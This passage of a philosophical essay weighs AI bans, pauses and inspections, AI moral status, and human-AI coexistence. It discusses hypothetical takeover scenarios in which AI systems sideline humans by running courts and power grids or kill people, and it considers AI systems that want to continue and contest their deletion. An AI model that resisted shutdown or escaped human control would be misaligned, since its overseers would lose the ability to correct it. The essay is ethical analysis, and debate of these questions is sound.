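A ban strong enough to work everywhere might need a powerful organisation to enforce it, which Bostrom warns could push the world towards totalitarianism. If governments banned civilian research but exempted their armies, the most capable systems would end up in military hands, where someone could use them to stage a coup. A treaty might also drive research into secret laboratories and lead countries to accuse each other of cheating.

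How much surveillance a ban requires depends on what it has to detect. Gan notes that outsiders can monitor computing power and tell whether it is being used to train models or to serve customers. As long as training takes large data centres, inspectors could check what happens in a few hundred buildings without reading people's private messages. International inspectors already visit nuclear plants without turning the host countries into police states.

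The objection becomes stronger as the necessary equipment gets cheaper. If someone could train a dangerous system on a home computer, enforcing a ban would mean monitoring every home, or at least every shop that sold computers. Bostrom describes a long pause during which chips and algorithms keep improving until home training becomes possible. Even if that didn't happen, lifting the ban could lead to a sudden jump in AI's abilities that people had no time to adapt to. A long ban would therefore have to slow progress in chips and algorithms too, which would mean controlling what scientists may study and publish.

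Letting the race continue can also concentrate power. The first company or country to control a superintelligence might have no rival, and it would not have been elected to rule the world. We therefore have to compare an inspectorate that courts and voters can restrain with a winner of the race that perhaps nobody could restrain. Where the threat is that AI will kill people, fairly intrusive inspections would be justified if they were necessary to keep everyone alive. But a permanent world dictatorship would make little sense as a way to stop AI systems from sidelining people, because it would sideline them too.

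Milder measures carry fewer of these risks. A company ahead of its rivals could use its lead to pause for more safety work, which Bostrom finds relatively attractive because the pause would end when a rival caught up. But he adds that current leads are only a few months. If American and Chinese companies were level, their governments could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. The delay would be shorter than under a permanent ban, but whoever enforced it would gain much less power.

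### Whether resistance would fix today's values

If people in 1700 could have permanently decided who would run the world, they would probably have excluded women and kept slavery. People today may be making mistakes that their descendants will find just as shocking, perhaps in how they treat animals. If humans always refuse to share power with wiser beings, they could preserve those mistakes for a very long time.

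This is a good objection to resisting all change, but keeping humans in charge does not keep their values the same. People abolished slavery by arguing about it, rebelling against it and eventually changing the law. Sidelining humans is more likely to stop such changes. If the AI systems that run the courts follow the values their designers had in 2035, and nobody can correct them, the bus driver's grandchildren will live by those values whether or not they agree. AI systems might improve their own values, but people could no longer overrule them if they didn't.

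A ban can last too long as well. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, and parliament has extended it several times since. Bostrom describes how a ban on AI could be prolonged in the same way if the people in power are always too young and healthy to need superintelligence urgently, since each generation of leaders may decide to wait a little longer. An expiry date makes this less likely but does not rule it out, as the Swiss example shows. People who resist to keep the future open should therefore not try to make their ban permanent.

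The objection is strongest in the case of people merging with AI. A law against replacing part of one's brain would impose one generation's idea of a good human life on people who might reasonably reject it. Society may still regulate dangerous implants and protect people who refuse implants, as it does with other medical treatment.

### AI systems that exist and AI systems that might

Resistance could also wrong AI systems if they have moral status. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) reports that in 1964 Hilary Putnam thought the civil rights of robots might become a problem much sooner than people expected. In 1985 William Lycan argued that it seems possible in principle to build artificial humans with as strong a claim to be called persons as we have. Such artificial humans, he wrote, would have exactly the same sort of moral rights as we do.

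Lycan argues that anyone who is as clearly a person as we are has the same moral rights, and that some artificial beings could be as clearly persons as we are. Someone could reject the second claim by denying that a machine can have the necessary mental life. But if a machine can, being built by engineers does not seem to affect its rights, since a child conceived in a laboratory dish has the same rights as any other child.

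These rights would belong to beings that exist. If Finneron-Burns is right that nobody can wrong those who never exist, refusing to build AI systems doesn't wrong the systems that are never built. Forgoing Bostrom's 10^29 potential lives a second would then wrong no one either, though it might still be a loss of value.

Once an AI system with moral status exists, resistance could wrong it. Suppose a company has built a system that makes plans, enjoys its work and does not want to end. If a government bans such systems and orders the company to delete this one, the government may wrong the system even if the ban is justified. It would be better to switch the system off and store a complete copy, because it could be restarted if people worked out how to live with it safely. But a long interruption might still harm it, much as putting a man into a coma for ten years against his will would harm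 him.

People may do more when an AI system threatens their lives. In the killing case, they may disable the network that is covering the farmland, even if the network has moral status, just as they may defend themselves against human attackers. A harmless system in another country keeps its protection, because being an AI does not make it responsible for what other AI systems do.

In the sidelining case, people could have a right to take back the courts and the power grid without having a right to enslave the systems that ran them. Norbert Wiener, a pioneer in the study of machine control, argued in 1960 that a slave's owner wants him to be both intelligent and obedient, but the more intelligent he is, the more he will insist on doing things his own way. If the same is true of AI, an arrangement that keeps very intelligent machines permanently obedient would be unstable as well as unjust.

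In the dying-out case, a few of the last humans might change their minds and want to start again. They would be free to have children, but not to make room for them by destroying the AI companions who had shared their lives. In the merging case, deleting the granddaughter who never had a biological body would mean killing a member of a human family.

People have a reason to resist early, before there are systems they could wrong by deleting them or keeping them in servitude. If people are unsure whether a planned system would be conscious, waiting to build it also spares them from choosing between its possible rights and their own safety.

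### Whether coexistence would satisfy both sides

Humans and AI systems could both have a future if neither replaced the other. Humans might keep their land, their children and control of their own governments, while AI systems with moral status might have legal protection, some resources and freedom from forced labour. For example, a bus driver could vote for human judges, and an AI system could challenge its deletion in court.

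Many successionists would have little reason to refuse coexistence, since happy and brilliant AI minds could exist without humans disappearing. Shiller already accepts that small human communities might remain. If Dan Faggella insists that humans step aside, coexistence would not satisfy him, but he would then have to explain why the successors need us to disappear.

Most people who resist replacement could accept coexistence, because it would preserve human life, leave room for loyalty to one's own kind and give people a say. Some would still object. Joanna Bryson thinks people should not create machines to which they would owe anything, and a religious person might reject the idea that a machine could have rights at all. Coexistence would also strain resources if AI systems multiplied quickly, since every new one might have a claim to electricity that a hospital needed.

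The main difficulty is that the arrangement might not last. If the AI systems became far more powerful than humans, people would keep their share only as long as the systems chose to respect it, and Philip Pettit would call that domination even if the systems always behaved well. If humans kept the power to switch every system off, the systems could make the same complaint. Small countries have faced this problem too, and they survive next to large ones partly because they have allies and the large ones need something from them. It is unclear what humans could offer a superintelligence, or who would take their side.

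People would have to agree on the terms for living with AI systems and test them while they could still enforce them. They might start with a few systems that had limited powers and a right to complain to an independent body, and give them more freedom as trust grew. A slow start would show whether the systems kept their promises even when they could gain by breaking them. Someone who wants humans and AI to live together therefore has a reason to support delay.
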